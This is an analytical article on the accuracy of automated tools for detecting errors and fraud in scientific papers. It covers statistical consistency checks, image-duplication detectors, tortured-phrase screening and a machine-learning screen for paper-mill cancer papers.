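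Papers with no errors also got a report. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, told Retraction Watch (*Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer*) that it was irritating to be emailed about a discussion of her paper and find only a comment saying it had zero errors. Hartgerink answered that comments after publication should also endorse sound work. Statcheck had flagged two results in another of Bishop's papers. She agreed that the paper needed fixing because the degrees of freedom were missing a number, but she thought the p-values were accurate.

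Bishop said she would accept an automated check that was right 99% of the time, but not one that was right 90% of the time. Depending on the settings, Statcheck's measured accuracy was either between those figures or above 99%. But her concern was that many people would spend time checking sound papers, and accuracy is the wrong measure of that. If the error rates in Schmidt's counts held for all 688,112 results, Hartgerink's reports contained about 29,000 correct flags and 19,000 incorrect ones. These estimates are rough because the validation sample was small and came from two journals.

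Other reactions were angrier. Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, called such unrequested policing "a new kind of harassment", as Pesquisa FAPESP reported. Mathias Kauff felt "a bit frightened and exposed" after statcheck flagged his paper for what he said was harmless rounding. On 20 October, the executive board of the German Psychological Society objected in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that the reports had appeared before authors could check or answer them and that false positives were hard to remove from PubPeer. It wanted authors to be able to respond before reports were posted, and false positives to be removed immediately. It also said that nobody should use statcheck in scientific articles or public posts until its error rates were clear.

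Statcheck's developers, including Hartgerink, replied five days later in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They said they had already measured the error rates and that the PubPeer project was Hartgerink's own. They also defended public discussion of errors, because their private letters to authors about mistakes had never led to a documented correction. In a separate letter under the same title, Hartgerink (2016) pointed to a team that had found real mistakes in its paper thanks to a report, and one member of the team called it a "great service". He also acknowledged that a bug in the version he had used mistook one way of writing a t-test for a chi-square test in 151 papers. He was rescanning the articles with a newer version and promised to post corrected reports.

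The developers had good reason to post the flags publicly, since private letters had achieved so little. But nobody had checked the flags by hand first, although the reports said this was necessary. Authors therefore had to do the checking after the accusations were already public.

### Statcheck as a routine check by journals

Few people objected to running statcheck before publication. The German society suggested that authors use it before submitting, and *Psychological Science* adopted it for incoming manuscripts. The publishing platform PsychOpen (2017) began running it on every accepted research article and asking authors to correct any inconsistencies.

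The best evidence that using statcheck during peer review reduces errors comes from Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*. They compared two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar journals that did not, before and after the change, using more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics. Inconsistencies overall, and those that affect statistical significance, both fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

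Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support, which seems right. The journals chose whether to adopt the program, and those that did may also have been tightening their standards in other ways. *Psychological Science*, for instance, had started awarding badges to papers with public data. The study also counted only statistics that the program could extract. An author can remove a statcheck warning by changing a correct p-value to match a mistyped test statistic, or by rewriting a result in a form that the program cannot read. Either change would lower the number of inconsistencies found without making the paper more accurate.

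### GRIM and impossible averages

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016, needs only a reported mean and the number of people it was calculated from. Suppose 17 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.45. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 58 gives a mean of 3.41 and a total of 59 gives 3.47, so a mean of 3.45 is impossible.

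A mean of 3.45 from 17 people is possible if each person's score is the average of three questions, because there are then 51 answers and 176/51 rounds to 3.45. A reader who overlooks the three questions in the methods section will accuse a sound paper. The mean is also possible if six of the 17 people skipped the question, since 38/11 rounds to 3.45. The researchers may also have allowed half points, or adjusted the mean for differences in age or some other factor. If none of these explanations applies, GRIM proves that the reported mean or number of people is wrong. The cause is often a typing mistake.

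GRIM loses power as samples grow. With 17 whole-number answers, only 17 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so a randomly mistyped mean has an 83% chance of being caught. With 90 answers, the chance is 10%. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't catch any errors.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and two of the articles needed extensive corrections. This is unusually direct evidence of precision because it compares the flags with the raw data. But nine out of nine is compatible with a true precision as low as about two-thirds, and precision may have been different for the twelve articles without data.

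### SPRITE and reconstructed data

A mean that passes GRIM can still be impossible given the reported standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread. SPRITE, which Heathers, Brown and two colleagues described in 2018, tries to reconstruct answers that fit both statistics. It starts with any set of whole numbers on the scale with the right mean. It then repeatedly raises one answer by a point and lowers another by a point, which keeps the mean unchanged, until the standard deviation also matches. Repeating the search gives many possible datasets.

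For example, suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and their mean is 1.50. The largest possible standard deviation is 1.28, which occurs only when 17 people choose 1, one chooses 3 and two choose 5. A paper that reports 1.40 contains a mistake. A reported value of 1.28 is possible, but readers can ask whether such lopsided answers are believable for that question. SPRITE can't settle this, since some real data are lopsided.

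The smallest possible standard deviation in this example is 0.51, so a reported 0.29 would be impossible too. But 0.29 is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people (1.28/√20), so it could have been reported by mistake. Many papers contain this mix-up, which can make honest data look invented. A failed search is also weaker evidence than an impossible mean, because unless the program has tried every combination, it may have missed one that works.

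### Carlisle's test of randomised trials

The English anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a check for randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Reports of such trials usually include a baseline table, which lists each group's average age, weight and so on before treatment. The check tests whether the differences between groups are about as large as random assignment would produce.

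For each row of the table, the method uses the groups' means, standard deviations and sizes to calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups. In properly randomised trials, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method then combines the rows into a single p-value for the trial. A value very close to 0 means the groups differ too much, and one very close to 1 means they are too alike. People who invent data often make the groups too alike because they underestimate how much groups differ by chance.

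In 2012 Carlisle applied this approach to 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii and found patterns that were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. An inquiry by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists that year concluded that 172 of 212 papers by Fujii contained fabricated data.

In 2017 Carlisle published a survey of the baseline tables in 5,087 trials from eight journals, 72 of which had already been retracted. By chance, 10% of trials should have had p-values within 0.05 of either 0 or 1. The figure was 15.2% among trials that had not been retracted and 43% among those that had. The test therefore responds to something more common in bad trials, but it was worse at picking out individual ones. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 caught 8 of the 72 retracted trials (11%) and also flagged 82 of the 5,015 others. Chance would account for about one of those 82. The rest had something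 odd in their baseline tables, which in some cases may have been undiscovered fraud. Carlisle also listed honest mistakes, correlated measurements and unusual methods of allocation as possible causes.

Correlation matters because the simplest way of combining the rows treats them as independent. Heavier people tend to have larger waists and higher blood pressure, so if chance puts a few more of them in one group, several rows shift together. If the method adds up scores from five rows, and each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, a threshold meant to flag 5% of sound trials will flag about 26%. Edward Mascha, Thomas Vetter and Jean-Francois Pittet raised this objection in their 2017 appraisal of the method and warned against treating its result as proof of fraud.

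Rounding can make groups look too alike. If two groups of 1,000 people have average ages of 53.8 and 54.1, a table rounded to whole years shows 54 for both. The difference appears to be zero, and a few such rows can make an ordinary trial look suspicious.

A mislabelled standard error has a much larger effect. Take two groups of 100 people with average ages of 61.2 and 60.4 and a standard deviation of 8 years. The difference has a p-value of about .48, which is unremarkable. If a paper prints the standard error, 0.8, and labels it a standard deviation, the ages seem to vary a tenth as much as they do, and the p-value for the same difference falls below one in a billion. Labelling a standard deviation as a standard error makes groups look too alike. The *New England Journal of Medicine* followed up its own trials on Carlisle's list and found that several had mislabelled terms of this kind.

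An extreme result therefore means that the printed table would be very unlikely if the researchers randomised patients individually, the rows are independent, and the labels and rounding are right. Any of these assumptions may be false. Palermo, Bouhassira and colleagues (2025), who edit journals on pain and anaesthesia, add in *Editorial commitment to trust and integrity in science* that the method is labour-intensive and doesn't apply where recruitment was not entirely random.

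### The PREDIMED trial

One of the *New England Journal*'s trials on the list had a real fault. PREDIMED followed 7,447 people in Spain at high risk of heart disease, and reported in 2013 that a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil or nuts cut heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by about 30% compared with advice to eat less fat. After Carlisle's survey, the researchers rechecked their records.

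The researchers found that not everyone had been randomised individually. At several sites, people who lived with an earlier participant had received the same diet as that person. At one site, an investigator had assigned whole clinics to a diet. In June 2018 the researchers retracted the paper, and the journal published a new version at the same time. The estimated benefit was almost the same, and it stayed similar when they left out 1,588 people whose assignment had, or might have, departed from the plan. But they described the results more cautiously, because people in the same household or clinic share habits and circumstances that may affect their health.

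Carlisle's test correctly detected a problem with the trial but could not have identified what it was. Readers would have been wrong to treat the flag as evidence of fabrication or to dismiss it as another labelling error. The researchers could work out what had happened because they had the assignment records, which outsiders did not.

Raw data can also reveal problems that a summary table hides. In a later study of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle judged that 44% of those with individual patient data contained false data, against 2% of those without. The problems he found included duplicated rows and impossible values. Part of the gap may arise because the journal was more likely to ask for patient data when it already had doubts about a trial.

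## How reliable are detectors of duplicated images?

Image checks look for pictures that should differ but are the same. In biology and medicine, pictures are often the data. Common examples are photographs of cells under a microscope and Western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains. If a paper shows the same photograph twice, once as treated cells and once as untreated cells, at least one of the labels is wrong.

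### How the software finds a match

*Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2024) describes a system that links papers sharing images. The system extracts the figures from each PDF, and a neural network cuts each figure into panels, because one figure may contain a dozen photographs and charts. The system keeps five types of panel, including microscope pictures, blots and body scans. It discards letter labels and schematic diagrams, which look alike in many papers and would cause false matches. A second network turns each panel into a list of numbers summarising its content. The list changes little if someone resizes, mirrors, crops or recolours the panel, so the system can find copies by looking for similar lists.

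After finding a similar pair, the software must still check that the two pictures share content. A common method is to match keypoints, which are small distinctive spots such as the corner of a cell or a speck of dust. The program describes the pattern around each spot in a way that doesn't depend on the picture's size or rotation, and it can test a mirror image to catch flipping. If 30 spots in one picture match 30 in another, and a single rotation, enlargement and shift lines them all up, the pictures probably overlap, even if someone has cropped one. Imagetwin shows users the matched keypoints and a confidence score.

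Duplicated images are harder to detect in biology than in ordinary photography, because tissue is full of repeated structures and many spots look alike. *BioTamperNet* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) compared several methods on images from retracted papers, using a scale on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two classic keypoint methods, SIFT and ORB, scored 0.14 and 0.21 at detecting content shared between two images. ORB scored 0.32 on microscope pictures but only 0.09 on blots. Newer systems, including the paper's own, do better by using neural networks trained on artificial forgeries.

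The number of false matches also depends on how many comparisons a program makes. A paper with 20 panels has 190 pairs to compare. Imagetwin's database holds over 100 million figures, according to *Imagetwin*, an entry in the member list of STM, a publishers' association. Checking the same 20 panels against that database takes over two billion comparisons. If a program wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a million, comparing panels within the paper would produce a false match in about one paper in 5,000, while searching the database would produce over 2,000 false matches for every paper. A database search therefore needs a far stricter threshold for a match, which makes it more likely to miss altered copies.

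### What people find by eye

The best-known measurement of image duplication used almost no software. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016), the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik looked through 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot", from 40 journals. Her two co-authors independently reviewed every paper she suspected, and the team counted a paper only if all three agreed. Both co-authors agreed with her on 90.4% of the suspected papers. The team counted 782 papers, or 3.8% of those Bik examined.

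The team sorted these papers by the most serious duplication in each:

| Category | What the images show | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | The same panel appears twice under different labels | 230 (29%) |
| Repositioning | Two images overlap, but one is shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 (46%) |
| Alteration | Someone has copied bands or cells within an image, or covered part of it | 196 (25%) |

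Bik and colleagues thought simple duplications were the most likely to be honest mistakes. They considered the other two categories "somewhat more likely" to be misconduct, because repositioning or altering an image takes conscious effort. The ranking is reasonable, but duplications in the second category can also be innocent. For example, a researcher may photograph the same slide twice, moving it slightly in between, and save one picture in the wrong folder.

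The 3.8% figure depends on what counts as inappropriate. An earlier study by Morten Oksvold found duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals. When Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals, they found a rate of 6.8%. They said that many of Oksvold's cases showed the same experiment twice, which they did not consider necessarily wrong. A tool that flagged all of Oksvold's cases would therefore have much lower precision by their definition than by his.

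The survey also did not measure recall. Bik and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed problems, and they compared images only within each paper. In the animal studies examined by Aquarius and colleagues, 133 of the 239 papers with image problems shared images with other papers. A person checking one paper at a time would have little chance of noticing these shared images.

### One journal checked by hand and by software

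In 2023 the biologist Sholto David checked every article in the journal *Toxicology Reports* for duplicated images, as he describes in *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*. Of 1,540 articles, 715 had relevant images. David checked these first by eye and then with the detector Imagetwin, and found inappropriate duplications in 115 of them, or 16%.

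David had found 74 of the 115 known cases (64%) by eye, and Imagetwin led him to the other 41. The software also found nearly all of the 74 and worked up to three times faster, according to The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024). Imagetwin therefore caught more cases than David's hand check. David (2023) says in *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports* that one of the duplications it found, a cloned area, was hard to see with the naked eye.

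These percentages aren't true recall, because nobody knows how many duplications both methods missed. The blog post *ImageTwin* (2023) calls the study pseudoscientific for this reason. That seems too harsh, since 41 extra cases are good evidence that the software finds duplications a careful expert overlooks. The post also says Imagetwin produces "numerous false positives" but gives no count. The post's author worked with the company's founder before the company cut ties.

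The study doesn't settle that dispute, because David didn't report how many of Imagetwin's matches he rejected. Two reviewers, Martyn Rittman and Allie Tatarian, asked for examples of false positives and for more discussion of what counts as appropriate duplication. They also objected that David alone had judged the images at both stages. He knew which matches came from the software, and nobody else checked his decisions.

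### Publishers' trials

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) ran Imagetwin on accepted manuscripts at its 15 journals for a year from March 2023. A specialist looked at each match and then compared the two images in Photoshop, whose "Difference" function shows black wherever they are identical. Staff reported a problem only if all three checks confirmed it. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports duplications in 248 of the 2,627 manuscripts screened, or 9.4%.

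They divided the 248 by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts to get their headline figure of 3.9%, compared it with Bik's 3.8%, and concluded that duplication had not become more common. But the 6,416 include manuscripts that the society did not screen with Imagetwin, while Bik looked at every paper in her sample. Comparing 9.4% with 3.8% is fairer, though it doesn't prove an increase either. Software can find duplications that Bik would have missed, and the society's staff may have counted reused controls that she would have accepted.

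The society resolved most cases by having the authors correct the figure or the text. It revoked six acceptances after the authors failed to give a satisfactory explanation or the original data. Settling a problem before publication took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time, compared with up to 10 hours after publication. The trial gives a good idea of how a journal can use the software but not of how accurate it is, because Chaturvedi and colleagues do not report how many of Imagetwin's matches the staff rejected or how many duplications it missed.

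Nine journals of the American Association for Cancer Research tested the rival tool Proofig from January 2021 to May 2022. Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports that editors ran 1,367 manuscripts through it, reviewed the matches, and contacted authors about 207 manuscripts. Twelve of these cases turned out not to be duplications, so Proofig and the editors together had a precision of 94%. Proofig's own precision was probably lower, because the editors had already removed matches they thought were wrong.

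Evanko also timed five editors on 27 manuscripts. By eye, they took 8 minutes per manuscript and found 5 duplications. With Proofig, they took 4.4 minutes and found 11. The editors always checked by eye first, so familiarity with the manuscripts may explain some of the time saved, but it is less likely to explain why they found more than twice as many duplications.

### Tests with known answers

Measuring a tool's own precision and recall requires images whose history is already known. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigPlag-Bench*, assembled 2,582 pairs in which one figure reused material from the other and 2,541 pairs that only looked similar. They used these to test general AI models, not Imagetwin or Proofig. The results for three of the models were:

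| Model | Recall | Precision | Similar but innocent pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.3% | about 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.4% | 85.9% | about 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 76.8% | about 30% |

(The last column follows from the precision, the recall and the number of pairs.)

All three models found nearly every case of reuse, so their main weakness was false accusations. Half the pairs in the test were real cases of reuse, which is far more than a journal would see. If only one similar-looking pair in 25 were real reuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6's precision would fall from 93% to about 36%. However, Cui and colleagues used a visual search engine to choose pairs without reuse that looked alike, and most pairs of figures in a journal would be easier to tell apart. About three-quarters of the reuse cases were artificial, so recall might be lower on images that someone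 had altered to avoid detection.

The companies publish less than this about duplication. In answer to a question about reliability on its *Image Duplication Detection* page, Proofig says that its findings are "consistent" and that it has validated them on hundreds of thousands of manuscripts, but it gives no false positive rate, precision or recall. Elsewhere Proofig claims "exceptionally low false-positive rates" but gives figures only for detecting AI-generated images. Imagetwin gives no error rates in its product descriptions on its home page and in STM's list. Editors therefore have no published figures for comparing the two tools on their main task.

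### Innocent matches

Many false positives are real duplicates that the authors had good reason to include. A common example is a control, such as the band for a protein that should be equally abundant in every sample. If several blots come from one experiment, the authors may properly show the same control beside each. ASM's journals require authors to disclose this, and undisclosed reuse of controls was among the most common reasons for duplication in ASM's trial. In those cases the software found a real fault, but one that could be fixed by adding a sentence to the caption.

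Authors may also show the same sample twice on purpose. They might print a wide view of some tissue and an enlargement of one part, or photograph the same cells in red light, in green light and in both together. The software can match the shapes, but a person has to read the caption to find out whether the match is deliberate.

Different images can also look alike for ordinary reasons. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* describes a check of stored scans in which most apparent duplicates were CT scans from a patient's consecutive visits, probably because the patient's condition had changed little and the hospital had used a standard procedure. Papers that use the same stock diagram also produce matches. A database search can also match a paper to its preprint, or to a review article that reprinted one of its figures with permission.

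Image compression can also make part of an image look copied and pasted. The common JPEG format divides a picture into small square blocks and discards fine detail in each. In a pale, smooth area, such as the background of a blot, many blocks can become identical. The original file can usually show whether compression was the cause, but it may no longer be available for an old paper.

### Faults that the tools miss

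A detector can find a duplicated image only if it has another copy to compare it with. David suspects that some authors in *Toxicology Reports* copied images from paywalled papers, which Imagetwin's database did not include. Aquarius and colleagues point out that a dishonest researcher can also photograph two separate areas of the same slide and present the photos as coming from different animals, which the software cannot detect by matching if the areas don't overlap.

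File format also affects the result. Aquarius and colleagues mostly scanned whole PDFs, but investigators have noticed that Imagetwin sometimes finds a duplication in a high-resolution image and not in the PDF that contains it, or the other way round. The algorithm also changed during Aquarius and colleagues' project, so they had to scan the papers several times. A clean result from 2023 may not hold for a newer version. Imagetwin never flagged some of the problems they found by eye.

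Some manipulation involves no duplication. David found tissue images in which someone appeared to have pasted enlarged cells into the centre and painted over the edges. He left them out of his count because he could not find a copied source. During ASM's trial, Imagetwin could not detect problems in graphs or line drawings, though Proofig now says its tool checks graphs.

AI-generated fakes are a bigger problem, and both companies now offer a separate check for them. Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection* reports that its check caught 95.41% of fake microscope pictures and wrongly flagged 0.0093% of real ones, or about 19 in 200,000. For blots, the figures are 97.68% and 0.0020%. Proofig does not say how many fakes it used or which AI models produced them, so the detection rates may not apply to newer image generators.

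Bik, who uses both tools, is much less impressed. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), she says the tools often miss AI-generated images or flag them with low confidence, and may wrongly flag low-contrast images from older papers. Compression before publication removes much of the fine detail that could show whether an image came from a camera.

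Her experience and Proofig's figures may both be accurate if the company tested cleaner images than those in old PDFs. If one microscope picture in 1,000 were AI-generated, then at Proofig's published rates, 91% of the pictures it flagged would be AI-generated. If the false positive rate on old, compressed pictures were 1%, that share would be about 9%.

Even a correct flag may not mean an image is fake. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist, told Times Higher Education that a researcher might use AI to sharpen a real photograph or remove noise from it. It is unclear whether such a picture should count as AI-generated.

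### What a confirmed duplication proves

If two images share the same fine detail, including dust and random speckle, they almost certainly come from the same specimen. Authors sometimes deny that their matching images do. When a PubPeer commenter pointed out that two tissue images in *Toxicology Reports* overlapped after rotation, one of the authors replied that the images came from different rats. David posted further comparisons, and the authors did not respond again.

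If an image is confirmed to appear under two different labels, at least one label is wrong and the paper lacks a picture it claims to show. The duplication alone cannot establish which label is wrong, whether the missing experiment took place, or who made the figure. How much this weakens the paper's conclusion depends on how much other evidence supports that conclusion.

Most of the publishers' evidence points to carelessness. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* followed up 59 duplications in one journal. It reports 41 corrections, 5 retractions and 13 cases with no action, and concludes that most of the duplications came from mistakes in preparing figures. In the cancer journals' trial, authors described 63% of the duplications as unintentional and another 28% as deliberate but only for presentation, so even an intentional duplication may not be an attempt to deceive.

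These figures rely heavily on what authors told the journals, and a dishonest author would also call a duplication a mistake. Bik and colleagues checked 2,425 other papers by researchers who had been first or last author on a paper with duplications. They found duplications in 11.1% of them, nearly three times the rate in their original sample. This suggests that the problem often lies in how particular researchers prepare figures, though the cause could be carelessness as well as fraud.

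The type of duplication is better evidence of intent. A researcher can easily insert the wrong file by accident, but would find it hard to copy one band of a blot into another lane without meaning to. Even then, the motive may be unclear. David found a tissue image with copied areas that gave the authors no obvious advantage, and wondered whether they had been covering an old label.

The original files are usually the best way to tell an honest mistake from fraud. An author who can produce the correct photograph, with a date that fits the experiment, has a strong case for an honest mistake. If the files are missing, the author may have invented the experiment or simply lost the data. ASM's journals could revoke an acceptance in such cases without deciding which had happened, because they only had to judge whether the evidence was good enough to publish.

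## How reliable are screens for paper mills, invented references and machine-written text?

Image detectors can expose a paper mill only if it reuses pictures. But a mill also has to supply text, references and authors for every paper it sells, and other software looks for signs that these were produced in bulk, such as odd wording, stock sentences and citations of works that don't exist. This evidence is less direct than an impossible mean or a duplicated photograph, because a strange phrase is not a fault in the research and only suggests something about how the paper was written.

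### Tortured phrases

Some published papers call breast cancer "bosom peril", kidney failure "kidney disappointment", lactose intolerance "lactose bigotry", or an artificial neural network a "fake neural organization". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described such wording in *Tortured phrases* (2021). These phrases usually appear when someone copies another paper and tries to get it past plagiarism checks with a text spinner, a program that replaces words with synonyms.

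Language models don't seem to produce tortured phrases. When the publisher Sage retracted a 2022 paper on coronary arteries, its notice said that such phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that he could reproduce the phrases with a spinner but not with language models, and Sage corrected the notice, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases*. If Cabanac is right, mills that have switched to language models no longer leave this trace, so a search for tortured phrases will find a smaller share of today's fake papers than of those from 2021.

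Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener to run that search. Every week it searches about 130 million publications for thousands of known phrases, according to *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025). Each phrase is a database query. One query finds papers that contain both "bosom" and "breast". Others find words that occur within five words of each other, which catches variants of the same phrase.

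Many of the phrases are also ordinary English. For example, the screener's public list, *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, shows 3,176 papers with "heart ailments" and 19,626 with both "malignant growth" and "cancer". The screener therefore reports only papers with at least five tortured phrases or one that is obviously wrong, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". According to the page *'Tortured Phrases' Detector*, 3% of the papers in which it finds any phrase meet this threshold.

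Five tortured phrases are much less likely than one to be a coincidence, but they aren't independent, because an author who translates a whole paper with a poor program may honestly produce several. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) holds that tortured phrases do not come from writing in a second language, while *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) allows that non-native writers may have used a small portion of them legitimately. Cabanac told The Transmitter, in *Publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, that one awkward phrase may be a coincidence or reflect difficulty with English, though the autism paper had 25.

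The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is certainly wrong, but it can't show by itself that a paper mill wrote the paper. Investigators treated it as a sign of a mill, and Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* counted nearly two dozen articles that used it or a close variant. Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term* reports a possible innocent origin for some of them. Many of the papers came from Iran, and the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translator who misread the dot would produce the phrase without copying anything.

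### Who confirms the flags

The screener's makers leave the final judgment to volunteers, who read the listed papers, mark them as problematic or genuine, and post their findings on PubPeer. This step removes some obvious false positives. For example, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expected the screener to flag it and relied on a human reader to see why the phrases were there.

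Volunteers can't keep up with the list, however. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) reported 2,088 suspect papers, of which users had judged 744 problematic and 1,344 were still awaiting assessment. Precision can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include a count of papers that users had cleared.

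A later study, *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, gives a rough idea of the technical errors. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a new program on articles from the publisher Hindawi. Among the first 200 results they checked, 48 were false positives, which they traced to faulty queries and to how the database indexed special characters and figures. They counted a result as correct if both programs found a listed phrase in the same article, so the test measures whether the phrases are present, not whether the papers are fraudulent.

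Finding new phrases automatically is harder still. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) had a recall of 87% but a precision of 61%, so about two in five of its suggestions were legitimate terms. An expert has to remove these before they enter the screener's list, or the screener would wrongly flag papers every week.

By January 2025 the screener had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases and had contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. In the larger cases, publishers found other evidence before they acted. IOP Publishing retracted 350 papers from two conference proceedings in 2022, but only 20 of them were on the screener's list, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). Those 20 flags and a whistleblower led the publisher to examine both volumes. It found that nearly all the papers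 cited unrelated work by the conference organiser or people at the organiser's institutions, and that reviewers' reports resembled one another. Some authors also said their work had been accepted immediately without review.

At another publisher, the flags led to far fewer retractions. Cabanac and the lawyer Kendra Albert reported tortured phrases, citation fraud and plagiarism in hundreds of papers from IEEE, an engineering society. IEEE evaluated the papers, found fewer than 60 that fell short of its standards, and had retracted 39, Medical Brief reported. Either many of the reports were mistaken or IEEE applied a lenient standard. We can't tell which from IEEE's count alone, because a publisher has its own reasons for finding few bad papers.

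### A classifier for cancer papers

A phrase list can find only wording that someone has already noticed. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, *BMJ*, January 2026) studied a program that learned to recognise paper mill papers without such a list. The study started from the idea that mills use templates, changing the name of a gene or a cancer and keeping most of the sentence. If so, a title and abstract might be enough to identify a mill's paper.

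The researchers took 2,202 retracted cancer papers tagged as paper mill products in Retraction Watch's database and added 2,202 controls, which they presumed to be genuine. They used 70% of these papers to train BERT, a language model that can learn to sort text into categories, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The trained model estimates how likely each sentence in a paper's title and abstract is to come from a paper mill, and flags the paper if the average probability passes a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to keep wrong flags rare.

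They tested it on retracted papers it had not seen, and then on a separate set that image investigators had listed as suspected paper mill products:

| Test set | Paper mill papers flagged | Controls left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers and controls | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Investigators' list and controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

Scancar and colleagues then ran the program on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the share passed 10% in 2022. A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper mill papers, and the researchers say it is not an accusation of misconduct.

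### What the 30% measures

The researchers measured false positive rates of 4% and 1%. The study also contains a figure of about 30% that is easy to mistake for the false positive rate. If the program flagged 30% of sound papers, it would have flagged close to 30% of the literature in the early 2000s, when paper mills were rare or did not exist, but it flagged about 1%. Even at the peak, it flagged only about 15% of all papers, including fake ones.

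The 30% is the share of flags that would be wrong if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, a rate the researchers assumed for the calculation and nobody has measured. With a recall of 87% and a specificity of 96%, the screen would then flag 87 of every 1,000 papers correctly and 36 wrongly, a precision of 71%.

The assumption doesn't fit the study's results very well. With those inputs the program would have flagged 12.3% of papers, but it flagged 9.87%. If we apply the correction for a tool's errors, a specificity of 96% implies that about 7% of the papers came from mills and that 38% of the flags were wrong. The 99% specificity measured in the second test implies that about 10% came from mills and that 9% of the flags were wrong. The study's accuracy figures are therefore compatible with anywhere from about 24,000 to 98,000 wrongly flagged papers, even if the controls were suitable.

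### Did the program learn fraud or geography?

The controls are the study's main weakness. The researchers wanted papers that were very unlikely to come from mills, so they chose a third of the training controls from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four leading journals, including *Cell*. To keep the program from relying on how Chinese authors write English, they added 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 papers by authors at Chinese institutions in the same four journals. None of these groups closely resembles the ordinary studies of genes in liver cancer that doctors at provincial Chinese hospitals publish. The program could have scored well by recognising the country, the topic or the standard of English, without detecting any sign of fraud.

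The program flagged 36% of cancer papers from China, 20% from Iran and 2% from the United States. Paper mills sell heavily to Chinese doctors, so we would expect a large difference even from an accurate program. But if this program also wrongly flags honest papers from China more often than those from elsewhere, part of the 36% comes from bias. The researchers answer that wrong flags were rare and that 90% of the paper mill papers the program missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all papers in the tests. They suggest that a program biased against Chinese authors would not have missed so many.

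That comparison is misleading. The 47% includes the controls, which were about half of the test papers, and hardly any controls can have been Chinese. Nearly all the Chinese papers must therefore have come from paper mills, so more than 90% of the paper mill papers would have been Chinese. If the program missed paper mill papers from every country equally often, about 90% of the missed ones would still be Chinese. The figure doesn't show how often the program flags honest Chinese authors, and the controls included too few such authors to measure that.

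The consequences are large. If recall is 87%, the 36% of Chinese papers flagged could mean any of the following:

| Assumed share of sound Chinese papers flagged | Implied share from paper mills | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 38% | 7% |
| 10% | 33% | 19% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% |

The uncertainty is much smaller for American papers. The program flagged only 2% of them, so even if every flag was wrong, its false positive rate there would be about 2%.

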